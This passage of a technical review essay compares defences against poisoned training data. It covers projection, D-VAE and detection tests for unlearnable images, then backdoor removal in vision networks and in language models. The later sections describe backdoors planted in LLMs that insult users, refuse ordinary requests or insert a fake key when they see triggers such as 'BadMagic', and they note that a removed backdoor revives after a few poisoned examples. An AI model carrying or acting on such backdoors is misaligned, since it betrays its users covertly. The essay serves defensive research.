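Sandoval-Segura and colleagues explain the limitation by the number of dimensions that projection removes, which is one per class. The clean results fit this explanation surprisingly well, with accuracy falling by 0.42 points per removed direction on CIFAR-10 and 0.47 on CIFAR-100.

Within CIFAR-100, however, the number of directions projected out is always 100, while accuracy after projection ranges from 25.24% to 51.23%. Leftover poison can't explain why three poisoned sets do better than the clean one. So what the directions contain must matter a good deal.

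Differences in the training schedule also confound the comparison between the two datasets. The researchers fitted the linear classifier for 60 passes on CIFAR-100 and 20 on CIFAR-10, and kept the learning rate at its initial value for 30 passes instead of five. Summed over all passes, the learning rate was nearly six times as large for CIFAR-100. The researchers had found that longer fitting often lowered the final accuracy, so some of the collapse may come from the schedule. CIFAR-100 also has only 500 images per class instead of 5,000, which makes it easier for the weights to fit individual photographs.

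The removal of real image content doesn't explain all of the lost accuracy either. If projecting out random noise removed only noise, accuracy on that poison should be almost as high as with ordinary training on clean data. It is 23 points lower on CIFAR-100 and four points lower on CIFAR-10, where it is about the same as on projected clean images (90.37% against 90.16%). The classifier may still pick up some real content, a little poison may remain, or some other part of the procedure may lower accuracy on every dataset.

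As a control, the trainer could remove 10 or 100 random directions from clean images and train on the result. If accuracy barely fell, the number of directions removed would matter little. Random directions would remove only 0.3% or 3.3% of the variation in the images on average, whereas fitted directions can remove far more.

A rough calculation shows how much more. In natural photographs, the power at each spatial frequency falls approximately with the square of the frequency. If we rank directions by how much variation they hold, the i-th therefore holds a share roughly proportional to 1/i. Ignoring the complications of colour, the most that k out of d directions can hold is

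(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d).

For 3,072 dimensions, this gives losses of about 34% for ten directions and 60% for 100. The fitted weights won't match the top directions exactly, so the real losses should be smaller. But smooth, blurred weights lie in the part of the space where photographs vary most.

### Would larger images suffer less?

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues expect projection to harm large images less, but none of the three main sets of experiments tests this. The 2023 paper uses a 100-class subset of ImageNet only to study the features that poisoned networks learn. Yu, Wang and colleagues leave projection out of their ImageNet comparison, as do Wang and colleagues in their 2026 tests.

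The calculation above gives some reason for doubt. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 dimensions, so removing 100 of them removes a share about 49 times smaller than on CIFAR-100. But the most variation those 100 directions could hold falls only from 60% to a little over 41%, because enlarging a photograph adds mostly fine detail, while its broad colours and layout still fit in a few directions. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, even the share of dimensions removed would be twice that on CIFAR-10.

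Large images also make the linear classifier more likely to memorise its training data. The ImageNet subset has 129,395 training images, fewer than the number of values in each image, so the classifier has more weights per class than images to fit. It can almost always fit such data perfectly, whatever the labels. With enough training, its weights may describe individual photographs instead of a poison pattern shared across images. Stopping early should reduce the problem, but nobody measured by how much in these experiments.

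### What rival defences cost

Yu, Wang and colleagues tested projection and several other defences on the same data. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean test images. The averages cover eight poisons on CIFAR-10 and seven on CIFAR-100, which omits the neural tangent generalisation attack (NTGA).

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean data (%) | CIFAR-10, poison average (%) | CIFAR-100, clean data (%) | CIFAR-100, poison average (%) |
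|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.57 | 15.69 | 77.61 | 9.34 |
| Projection with strong augmentation | 86.78 | 63.19 | 33.12 | 31.09 |
| Adversarial training | 85.17 | 74.68 | 59.65 | 51.32 |
| Adversarial augmentation | 92.27 | 65.06 | 69.09 | 38.96 |
| Greyscale | 92.74 | 38.29 | 71.59 | 29.37 |
| JPEG compression | 85.47 | 82.64 | 57.85 | 56.49 |
| AVATAR | 89.61 | 84.67 | 61.09 | 57.00 |
| D-VAE | 93.29 | 90.01 | 70.72 | 66.20 |

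Image shortcut squeezing (ISS) has three operations: converting to greyscale, applying JPEG compression and reducing the number of colour levels. ISS takes almost no computation, but each operation suits different poisons, and a trainer without clean test images can't tell which to choose. JPEG is the safest single choice. At a very low quality setting of 10, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 never fell below 77%, but that setting visibly damages the images. At a setting of 70, its average accuracy over the eight poisons dropped to 56.42%.

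Unlike the other methods in the table, AVATAR needs its own clean images to train its diffusion model. Its results also vary between papers. On autoregressive noise (AR), Yu, Wang and colleagues report 89.64%, while Hapuarachchi and colleagues report 36.00%.

D-VAE, the autoencoder method that Yu, Wang and colleagues propose themselves, has the lowest clean cost on CIFAR-10 and the highest average on both datasets. It trains a network to produce a rebuilt image x̂ and an estimated perturbation p̂ by minimising

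‖x − x̂‖² + ‖(x − x̂) − p̂‖² + λ · max(KLD, target).

The first term rewards a faithful copy, and the second makes p̂ account for whatever the copy misses. KLD measures the information in the compressed code, and the third term penalises any amount above the target, so the code can't preserve everything.

Their theory helps explain why this limit harms clean images less than projection does. Take a single feature whose averages in two classes lie δ on either side of a midpoint, with spread σ within each class, and let r = δ/σ. They prove that the feature's contribution to KLD lies between

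½ ln(1 + r²) − ln 2 and ½ ln(1 + r²).

A weak real feature with r = 0.5 contributes at most 0.11, while a strong shortcut with r = 5 contributes at least 0.94. A tight limit therefore restricts the shortcut but leaves the weak feature nearly intact. Projection has no such threshold and removes ten directions completely, whether they hold a perfect shortcut or a weak real feature. The theorem covers an idealised case, but the losses of 1.28 and 7.79 points on clean data are consistent with it.

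On the 100-class ImageNet subset, D-VAE lowered clean accuracy from 80.52% to 76.78%, and accuracy averaged 75.00% across four poisons. DUNE, a poison that combines noise with a colour shift, largely defeats D-VAE.

Projection's remaining advantage is its short computing time. On one graphics card, D-VAE took 41 minutes, including training the final classifier. That is far less than adversarial training takes, but two and a half times as long as ordinary training. Yu, Wang and colleagues give no time for projection, but it should take barely longer than ordinary training because its linear classifier adds so little work.

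The nonlinear transformations of Hapuarachchi and colleagues seem to work against more poisons than projection does. The method brightens, darkens, blurs or recolours copies of the images and adds the copies to the training set. In their results over 13 poisons on CIFAR-10, it averages 87.66% and projection averages 73.70%.

The comparison favours their method, however, because they used networks pretrained on ImageNet for it and a ResNet-18 without pretraining for projection. Pretraining can itself undo much of a poison's effect. On data poisoned with self-ensemble protection, a pretrained VGG16 reached 83.81% accuracy with no transformations, against 24.88% for one trained from scratch. They also give no result for clean CIFAR-10, so the effect on clean-data accuracy is unknown.

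*When Priors Backfire* reports that an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 with no defence reached 55.73% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 and 55.22% on robust error-minimising noise (REM). Both are more than 20 points above what Yu, Wang and colleagues got from projection. Pretraining helped less against LSP (36.98%), and the paper's own poison, BAIT, cut the pretrained network's accuracy to 20.77%. BAIT is designed around one perturbation per class, the kind that projection removes best, so pretraining and projection might complement each other.

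### Detecting poison before projecting

A trainer could avoid reducing performance on clean data by projecting only when there is evidence of poison. The linear classifier can provide some of that evidence. In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, Zhu, Yu and Gao train a simple model on the suspect images and treat the dataset as poisoned if the model labels more than 70% of them correctly. The model is either a linear classifier or a two-layer network with as many hidden units as the image has values. A three-layer network would fit clean images too well to distinguish them from poisoned ones.

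| Data | CIFAR-10, linear (%) | CIFAR-10, two-layer (%) | CIFAR-100, linear (%) | CIFAR-100, two-layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 46.53 | 57.33 | 31.71 | 26.52 |
| Class-wise random noise | 100.0 | 99.13 | 99.86 | 84.19 |
| Sample-wise EM | 99.99 | 99.77 | 99.37 | 83.94 |
| Error-maximising noise | 82.48 | 97.52 | 37.41 | 83.34 |
| REM | 78.49 | 99.41 | 40.25 | 89.94 |

The linear test detects all four poisons on CIFAR-10 but misses the last two on CIFAR-100. The two-layer network detects every poison in the table. In a wider evaluation, the 70% threshold gave no false alarms on three clean datasets, but the linear test missed six poisoned datasets and the two-layer network missed one.

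Judging by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' linear fits, the linear test would also miss TAP and AR on CIFAR-10. It would miss NTGA too, unless NTGA's low figure reflects mismatched labels.

Lowering the threshold is risky because the classifier's accuracy on clean data depends on how it is trained. Zhu and colleagues got 46.53% on clean CIFAR-10, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues got 53.94% with a different optimiser. A threshold of 50% would pass the dataset with the first result and flag it with the second. On large images, a classifier trained for long enough could reach 100% on clean data by memorising the images. Testing it on held-out images from the same dataset should help, since a shared poison pattern would still predict their labels and memorised details would not.

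The trainer should run the test before any augmentation, as with projection. With strong augmentation, even the two-layer network scored 27.41% on clean CIFAR-10 and 27.28% on EM, too close to tell the two datasets apart.

Zhu and colleagues offer a second test that doesn't depend on linear separability. The trainer subtracts half the pixel range from every training image, trains a ResNet-18 on the result, and tests it on unshifted images held out from the same dataset. The shift disrupts real features much more than it disrupts the poison. Accuracy was 49.08% on clean CIFAR-10 but 90.96% on CIFAR-10 poisoned with AR, which the linear test misses. The test requires training a full network but is still far quicker than adversarial training.

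Detection becomes less reliable when only some images are poisoned. With 60% of the images poisoned, all five poisons tested stayed above the threshold, but with 40% only two did. Missing a poison matters less in these mixtures, because networks learn well from the clean images.

D-VAE can also identify individual poisoned images, but it wrongly flags many clean images when few are poisoned. Judging from the figures of Yu, Wang and colleagues, when 20% of the images were poisoned with EM, it flagged all of the poisoned images and about 10% of the clean ones. With REM, it flagged about 55% of the clean ones.

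### Choosing without knowing

Suppose the trainer thinks the data are poisoned with probability q. Let c be the clean cost of a defence and g the accuracy it would restore if the poison were there. Using the defence raises expected accuracy if

q > c / (c + g).

Based on Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' ResNet-18 results for class-wise random noise, projection is worthwhile on CIFAR-10 if the chance of poisoning is above about 5%. On CIFAR-100, the chance must be above about 49%, compared with 21% for adversarial training. If the likely poison is TAP, the chance must be above about 38% on CIFAR-10, because projection restores little of the lost accuracy. Projection isn't worthwhile against AR noise at any probability, because it slightly lowered accuracy.

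The linear test improves these odds. If the classifier's accuracy is close to the clean level, its weights probably reflect real content. The data may be clean or may carry a poison, such as AR, that projection can't remove. Projection is a poor choice in both cases. The trainer can then run the two-layer or pixel-shift test and, if either finds poison, use D-VAE or JPEG compression instead.

Very high linear accuracy makes projection worth trying but doesn't guarantee that it will work, as sample-wise EM shows. On a dataset with many classes and small images, the damage projection does to real content is a reason to choose another defence, even when high linear accuracy correctly indicates poisoning.

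A small set of trustworthy test images would settle most of this more directly. Hapuarachchi and colleagues point out that the poison leaves the pictures recognisable, so a trainer can find or take clean photographs of the same classes. With 500 of them, the standard error of a measured accuracy near 90% is about 1.3 points, which is easily small enough to show whether a network has learned a shortcut and whether projection has repaired it. Reliably measuring a four-point loss in accuracy from projection on clean data would take more images, or a comparison of both networks' answers on the same images.

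## Backdoors: removing a trigger's direction inside a trained network

To plant a backdoor, a poisoner adds a trigger, such as a small white square, to some of the training images and usually changes their labels to a single target class. The trained network classifies ordinary images normally but assigns almost any image that carries the trigger to the target class. Testing on clean images therefore doesn't reveal a backdoor, although it does reveal an unlearnable dataset, which makes the network classify those images badly. Researchers measure a backdoor's harm by the attack success rate, the share of triggered images from other classes that the network assigns to the target class.

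In *InstantForget*, Yu (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with four kinds of trigger. On average, the networks classified 95.4% of clean images correctly, and the attack success rate was 99.5%.

### Why a fit to the pixels may miss a trigger

A backdoor may need far fewer altered images than an unlearnable dataset does. Suppose the poisoner takes images from other CIFAR-10 classes, adds a fixed trigger and relabels them as aeroplanes, alongside the 5,000 real ones:

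| Triggered images | Share of the training set (%) | Share of images labelled "aeroplane" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10 | 50 |
| 500 | 1 | 9 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 1 |

The first training step of a logistic regression depends on class averages, so the last column also gives the trigger's strength in the early aeroplane weights. A linear classifier could well find a trigger present in 5,000 images, but if only 50 carried it, the weights would mostly reflect ordinary photographs. Later steps help a little, because the relabelled images stay hard to classify and keep influencing the weights. But a linear classifier also misclassifies nearly half of clean CIFAR-10, so some 23,000 ordinary images influence the weights too.

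Some triggers have no fixed direction in pixel space. WaNet, for example, slightly warps the image, so the change to the pixels depends on the photograph, as it does with class-wise blurs.

Nobody appears to have published a test of pixel projection on backdoored training data. Even if it worked, it would reduce the network's accuracy on clean inputs, which the backdoor had left high.

### When removing the direction costs nothing

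How much removing a backdoor harms a linear model depends on how clean data are distributed along the trigger's direction. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor. The example is x_p = ru, where u is a unit vector and r is the poison's strength, and its label is the class the poisoner wants. At test time, the poisoner adds a multiple of x_p to any input.

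In one special case, clean data have zero mean and zero variance along u, so uᵀx = 0 for every clean x. One of their theorems states that the backdoor then leaves clean predictions exactly as they were. To see why, split the classifier's weights into f = g + au, where g is perpendicular to u. A clean example gets the score gᵀx, and the poisoned one gets ar. The training loss, with C setting the weight of errors, splits in the same way:

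[½‖g‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y gᵀx)] + [½a² + C max(0, 1 − ar)].

The first bracket contains only clean data, so the best g is the classifier training would have found without the poison. The second contains only the backdoor, and if r is greater than 1/√C, the best a is 1/r, which gives the poisoned example a score of exactly 1.

Projecting out u therefore turns f back into g and deletes whatever the poisoner adds to a test input, without changing any clean prediction.

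Projecting out the fitted weights f, as the pixel method does, would be a mistake here. For example, if g has length 1 and r is 10, then a is 0.1. The classifier has learned the backdoor perfectly, but its weights point almost entirely along g, so projecting out f would leave 99.5% of the trigger's length and remove about 99% of the signal that the clean classifier uses.

Peinemann and colleagues confirmed the special case in which clean data do not vary along the trigger's direction, u. They added an extra input that was zero in all clean examples, and clean and poisoned linear models then gave the same predictions on 100 test samples, to two decimal places. Real photographs, however, vary at least slightly in almost every direction. When clean data vary along u, removing u changes a clean score by (uᵀf)(uᵀx), which is small if the data barely vary in that direction or the model barely uses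 it.

The general attack uses a random direction and also works on ordinary networks. But on CIFAR-10, the test-time trigger's norm was about four times that of the largest clean image, so the trigger would be easy to notice.

### Projection on a network's last features

A network turns each image into a list of internal values, called features, and its last layer computes the class scores from them. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 has 512 of these features. A trigger with no fixed direction in the pixels may still shift the features in a consistent direction. A defender could remove that direction from a trained network without retraining it.

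Yu tested this under ideal conditions, giving the defender 5,000 training images both with and without the trigger. If H_t and H_c hold the triggered and clean features, with one row per image, the differences are

D = H_t − H_c.

Singular value decomposition then finds the directions that account for most of D. With the first k of them as the columns of U, the edit replaces each feature vector h with

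(I − αUUᵀ)h.

α sets how much of each direction to remove, and α = 1 removes it completely. The direction comes from a known trigger, whereas the pixel method must infer it from a classifier fitted to the whole training set. Subtracting matched pairs also cancels much of what the photograph contributes. This avoids the problem Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had with some unlearnable datasets, where the fitted weights looked like those from clean photographs.

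The audit used four triggers, each in 10% of the training images:

- BadNets puts a patch five pixels wide in the top-left corner.
- WaNet warps the image.
- Blended mixes a fixed pattern into the whole image.
- SIG adds a pattern of waves.

For each trigger and each of three random seeds, the audit tested 54 combinations of k and α and selected the one with the lowest sum of attack success and lost accuracy. For every trigger, the best combination removed one direction completely.

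| Trigger | Attack success after projection (%) | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Target's average lead after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 13.9 | 1.9 | −0.667 |
| WaNet | 68.3 | 2.3 | 0.108 |
| Blended | 88.8 | 2.0 | 0.444 |
| SIG | 94.1 | 0.8 | 0.754 |

Only the BadNets backdoor mostly disappears. SIG and Blended survive almost intact, and WaNet still succeeds on two-thirds of images, even though the defender had perfect pairs.

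The projection removed the relevant direction. For all four triggers, that direction was nearly parallel to the last layer's weights for the target class, with cosines between 0.93 and 0.97.

Yu explains the failures with the logit-triplet gap. This is the target's lead over the next-best class before projection, minus the fall in the target's score and the rise in the best other score caused by projection. Across the 12 combinations of trigger and seed, the gap had a correlation of −0.982 with the share of images that changed class. But the gap equals the target's lead after projection, which is shown in the last column above. A positive lead means by definition that the image stays in the target class, so the correlation mostly restates the result.

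A likelier explanation is that the edit comes too late. By the last layer, the network may have replaced most of the evidence for a bird with evidence for an aeroplane. Projection can remove the aeroplane evidence but can't restore the bird evidence, so the classes end up nearly tied and small remaining differences determine the prediction. Consistent with this, the top class leads by only a small margin after projection. Accuracy on clean images drops little because they still carry strong evidence for their own classes.

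LEACE, the concept-erasure method, did even worse on the same pairs, leaving average attack success at 99.2%. With equal numbers of triggered and clean features, LEACE moves the two groups' averages to their midpoint, so triggered images probably keep about half of their shift towards the target.

Yu's InstantForget replaces suspicious features instead of projecting them. It flags features that lie unusually far from those of clean images and swaps them for the average feature of the non-target classes. This reduced average attack success to 7.1%, though the WaNet attack still succeeded 27.7% of the time. Clean accuracy fell from 95.4% to 89.2% because the method also flags nearly a tenth of clean images. The defender needs to know the target class, and every flagged image gets the same replacement, so the method blocks the attack without recovering the right label. Attack success was 99.6%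 when the poisoner trained the network to keep triggered features close to clean ones.

### Removing the direction from every layer

Better results from editing earlier layers support the idea that the last one is too late. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, studied networks whose layers all add their results to a shared running total, the residual stream. They average the difference between triggered and clean activations (the values inside the network) at one layer, and scale it to length one to get a direction r. They then edit the embedding layer and every matrix that writes to the stream:

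W_new = W − rrᵀW.

The output of each edited matrix is now perpendicular to r, so none of them can write the trigger's signal in that direction.

Across 33 models, average attack success fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The defense clearly failed only against Blended on CIFAR-100. Average attack success was 0.3% on CIFAR-10, where the attacks tested included BadNets, Blended and WaNet.

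The edited models also classified 64.7% of triggered images correctly, up from 2.1%. Stopping the trigger's signal early therefore preserves most of the evidence for the original object. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least part of the remaining gap to the trigger distorting the image. The comparison with the audit is confounded by architecture, because one used transformers and the other a ResNet-18. Editing every layer of a ResNet-18 with the audit's pairs would separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of which layers are edited.

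The method is not offered as a defence, because defenders seldom know the trigger in practice. The direction is also specific to one model and one trigger, as *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) notes.

### Language models and the cost to refusals

A language model with a backdoor might insult its user whenever a prompt contains a certain word. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) found that the direction for such a backdoor can overlap with the directions a model uses to refuse harmful requests. When they overlap, removing the backdoor's direction can make the model less safe. The paper's method, NEEDLE, removes the backdoor's direction while protecting the refusal directions.

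To find the backdoor direction b at each layer, they run the model on 100 prompts with and without the trigger, average the activations over the generated text, and take the difference. They also remove the part of the difference that points along the average for ordinary responses. Another 100 pairs, of refused and answered harmful requests, give four perpendicular refusal directions, which form the columns of R. The edit is

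W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖², where u = (I − RRᵀ)b.

Since bᵀu = ‖u‖², the edited matrix's output has no component along b. Since Rᵀu = 0, its output along the refusal directions is unchanged for any given input. Protecting refusals makes the edit larger, by a factor of 1/√(1 − c²) compared with removing b alone, where c is the cosine between b and the refusal space. For the insult backdoor, c averaged 0.40 on one model and 0.59 on the other, which makes the edit 9% and 24% larger.

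Editing one layer also changes the inputs to the next. NEEDLE therefore works through layers 12 to 34 in order and fits a small correction at each one to keep the refusal signal close to its original value.

Kim and colleagues tested two models with about four billion parameters each, Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They planted three behaviours: insulting the user, refusing ordinary requests and inserting a fake secret key into code. They paired each behaviour with two triggers, the word "BadMagic" and a statement of the current year, and the table averages the six resulting attacks. A negative capability loss means that capability improved, and the last column in each group shows the change in the rate of harmful responses.

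| Defence | Gemma: attack success (%) | Gemma: capability lost (%) | Gemma: harmful responses (points) | Qwen: attack success (%) | Qwen: capability lost (%) | Qwen: harmful responses (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEEDLE | 1.67 | 0.48 | +3.95 | 5.00 | 0.72 | −3.74 |
| OSFT | 29.42 | −0.70 | +5.96 | 29.58 | −1.90 | +3.44 |
| CROW | 5.00 | 14.80 | +19.78 | 63.25 | 4.49 | +3.55 |
| BD-VAX | 37.58 | −1.64 | +6.49 | 27.75 | −3.89 | +1.35 |

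Without a defence, attack success was above 99% on both models. The three competing defences all fine-tune the model. OSFT is the fairest comparison because it is also given the trigger, which it inserts into ordinary prompts with normal answers. CROW and BD-VAX work without access to the trigger.

The apparent safety gain on Qwen comes mainly from one attack, where harmful responses fell by 28.52 points. They rose by an average of 1.2 points across the other five attacks.

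NEEDLE reduced attack success to zero for the code backdoor on both models. On Qwen, attack success with the best competing method was still 74% for one trigger and 33% for the other.

The backdoor that makes the model refuse ordinary requests was harder for NEEDLE to remove, with attack success of up to 6.5% on Gemma and 15.5% on Qwen. Its direction is close to the refusal directions that NEEDLE protects. OSFT reduced attack success to 0.5% in all four tests, but harmful responses rose by 12 to 19 points.

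Protecting refusals limited the rise in harmful responses on the one attack where it was tested separately. Removing the backdoor direction from Gemma without this protection raised harmful responses by 14.01 points. Protecting a single refusal direction reduced the increase to 11.62 points, and the full method reduced it to 5.83.

NEEDLE also removed the insult backdoor from a 12-billion-parameter Gemma, leaving attack success at 0.5%. The evidence doesn't cover unknown triggers or backdoors designed to evade this kind of edit. The tested attacks had fixed, easily recognised outputs, and real backdoors may be more varied.

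### Estimating the direction without the trigger

A defender who doesn't know the trigger may still be able to estimate its direction. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) planted backdoors in adapters, small sets of extra weights that people share to customise a language model. An adapter with matrices B and A changes a layer's weights by a multiple of BA. Their adapters had rank eight, so whatever one adds to a layer's output lies in at most eight directions.

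The method adds harmless endings such as "thank you" to prompts, records how the adapter's output changes, and removes the main direction of that change from the adapter's B matrix. These endings are unrelated to the trigger, but they mostly activate the adapter's strongest direction, which also carries much of the backdoor. In tests on a model with half a billion parameters, this eliminated the backdoor, as did the same procedure with the real trigger.

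Removing a single direction works only if the backdoor is concentrated in it. On another model, Spark-X2.6-4B, this reduced attack success only from 17.5% to 16.2%. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) instead compares the backdoored model's weight changes with a reference meant to resemble harmless training, and removes directions that differ from the reference by more than 50 degrees.

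Removing a direction can also leave a backdoor easy to restore. Fu and Gao took a model whose attack success had fallen to zero and trained it on five poisoned examples. One pass through them restored attack success to 100%, while the same training left a model that had never had the backdoor at 0%. Removing six directions from both sides of the adapter's weight change eliminated this difference. The practical danger is limited because the previously clean model also reached 100% after a second pass, so anyone able to retrain the model could plant a new backdoor almost as easily as revive the old one.

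Fu and Gao also tested an adapted version of NEEDLE, which left attack success at 27.5% across 240 prompts. The five examples then fully restored the backdoor. The adapted version protects one direction of ordinary behaviour instead of the four refusal directions, so this isn't a direct repeat of the October work. With only eight directions available, the backdoor also overlaps heavily with ordinary behaviour. On average, 55% of the main trigger direction's energy lay in the protected direction, so the edit had to leave that part in place.
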